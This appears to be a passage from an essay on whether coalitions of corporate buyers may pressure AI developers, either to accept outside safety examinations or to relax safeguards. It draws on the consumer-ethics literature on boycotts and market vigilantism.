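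Hussain's argument is stronger against a coalition than against a single shopper. Fink and Schubert concede that if enough consumers join a boycott, they can become a buyers' cartel and leave people worse off. They add that such cartels are stable only under restricted conditions and do less damage when the seller is also powerful, as frontier AI companies are. In their view, the state has the main duty to protect people from the effects of economic change, and consumers take on that duty only if the state fails.

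In *Ethical Consumerism*, Barry and MacDonald (2018) defend what they call "market vigilantism". They list paying more for fair-trade coffee and threatening to withhold purchases as ways to change the world, alongside political activism, volunteering and donations. If the comparison is right, ten companies need no more mandate to ask for an examination than a charity needs to campaign for one. But a charity usually has to persuade people, whereas a large enough coalition can take away a supplier's revenue.

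In *Consumption and Social Change*, Hassoun (2019) rejects both the view that buyers seeking social change must act democratically and the view that they may promote any change they believe is good. Under just institutions, people may buy as they like if they follow the rules. Without just institutions, they may pursue change that is genuinely positive, within moral limits. A coalition would therefore have to be correct, not just sincere, in believing that the change it seeks is good.

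Hussain's list seems more useful as advice on how to run a coalition than as a test of whether it may exist. A coalition could invite hospitals and consumer groups to help write its conditions, and give each member one vote regardless of how much it spends. That would also partly satisfy another view Hassoun describes, that ethical buying must equalise bargaining power.

The coalition should treat suppliers fairly too. Courts have rules of evidence and let the accused hear and answer the charges. Chris MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, points out that vigilantes generally act without such safeguards and sometimes pick the wrong person. MacDonald is writing about violence, but a coalition could also punish a developer for something it had not done. It should show the developer the evaluator's findings and give it time to reply before members move any spending.

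### Conditions that people would dispute

California's disclosure law does not require outside audits. Hussain's conditions would let buyers fill that gap if legislators never considered audits, but if legislators considered and rejected them, buyers should apparently campaign for a new law instead. That seems too strict, because legislators may decline to make audits compulsory because of the cost to small developers, without deciding that no customer should ask for one. For example, the universities that wanted clothing companies to pay a living wage were not overruling any minimum-wage law.

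An elected government may also oppose a condition, as the Pentagon opposed Anthropic's limits on military use. Respect for democracy gives buyers a strong reason to obey a law passed after open debate, but a much weaker reason to follow a minister's wishes. The American government answers only to American voters, but a stolen model could harm patients in Kenya. Ten American companies don't represent those patients either, which is another reason to give outsiders a say in the coalition.

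Some conditions would help members or large developers by raising their rivals' costs. A $30 million examination costs less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue but 10% of the revenue of a developer with $300 million in sales. Motives are hard to prove and often mixed, so a better test is whether a cheaper rule would protect people nearly as well. The coalition could pay small developers' fees from a common fund or exempt less capable models. If members rejected an equally safe and cheaper alternative, outsiders would have good reason to suspect their motives.

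Buyers could also use the same methods to demand fewer restrictions. Suppose ten drug and cybersecurity companies threaten to leave a developer unless it removes safeguards that block their scientists' legitimate questions about viruses and hacking. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether consumers who may pressure companies to treat animals better may also pressure pharmacies. Fink and Schubert's example is a boycott of pharmacies that sell the morning-after pill. Anyone who defends market pressure for safety has to allow it for causes they dislike, or explain why those causes are different.

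Hussain's conditions have the advantage of applying equally to both sides. Hassoun's view favours whichever coalition would improve matters, but each coalition will believe that it would.

The two coalitions differ in who suffers if they are wrong. If an examination proves useless, developers and buyers lose time and money, and some patients may wait longer for a drug the new model could have helped discover. If removing a safeguard proves dangerous, people who never agreed to the risk could die. The companies that want fewer restrictions should therefore have to provide stronger evidence, but their complaint may still be fair. They could ask the developer to relax the safeguards only for scientists whose identity and work it has checked, which would meet most of their needs without giving criminals the same help.
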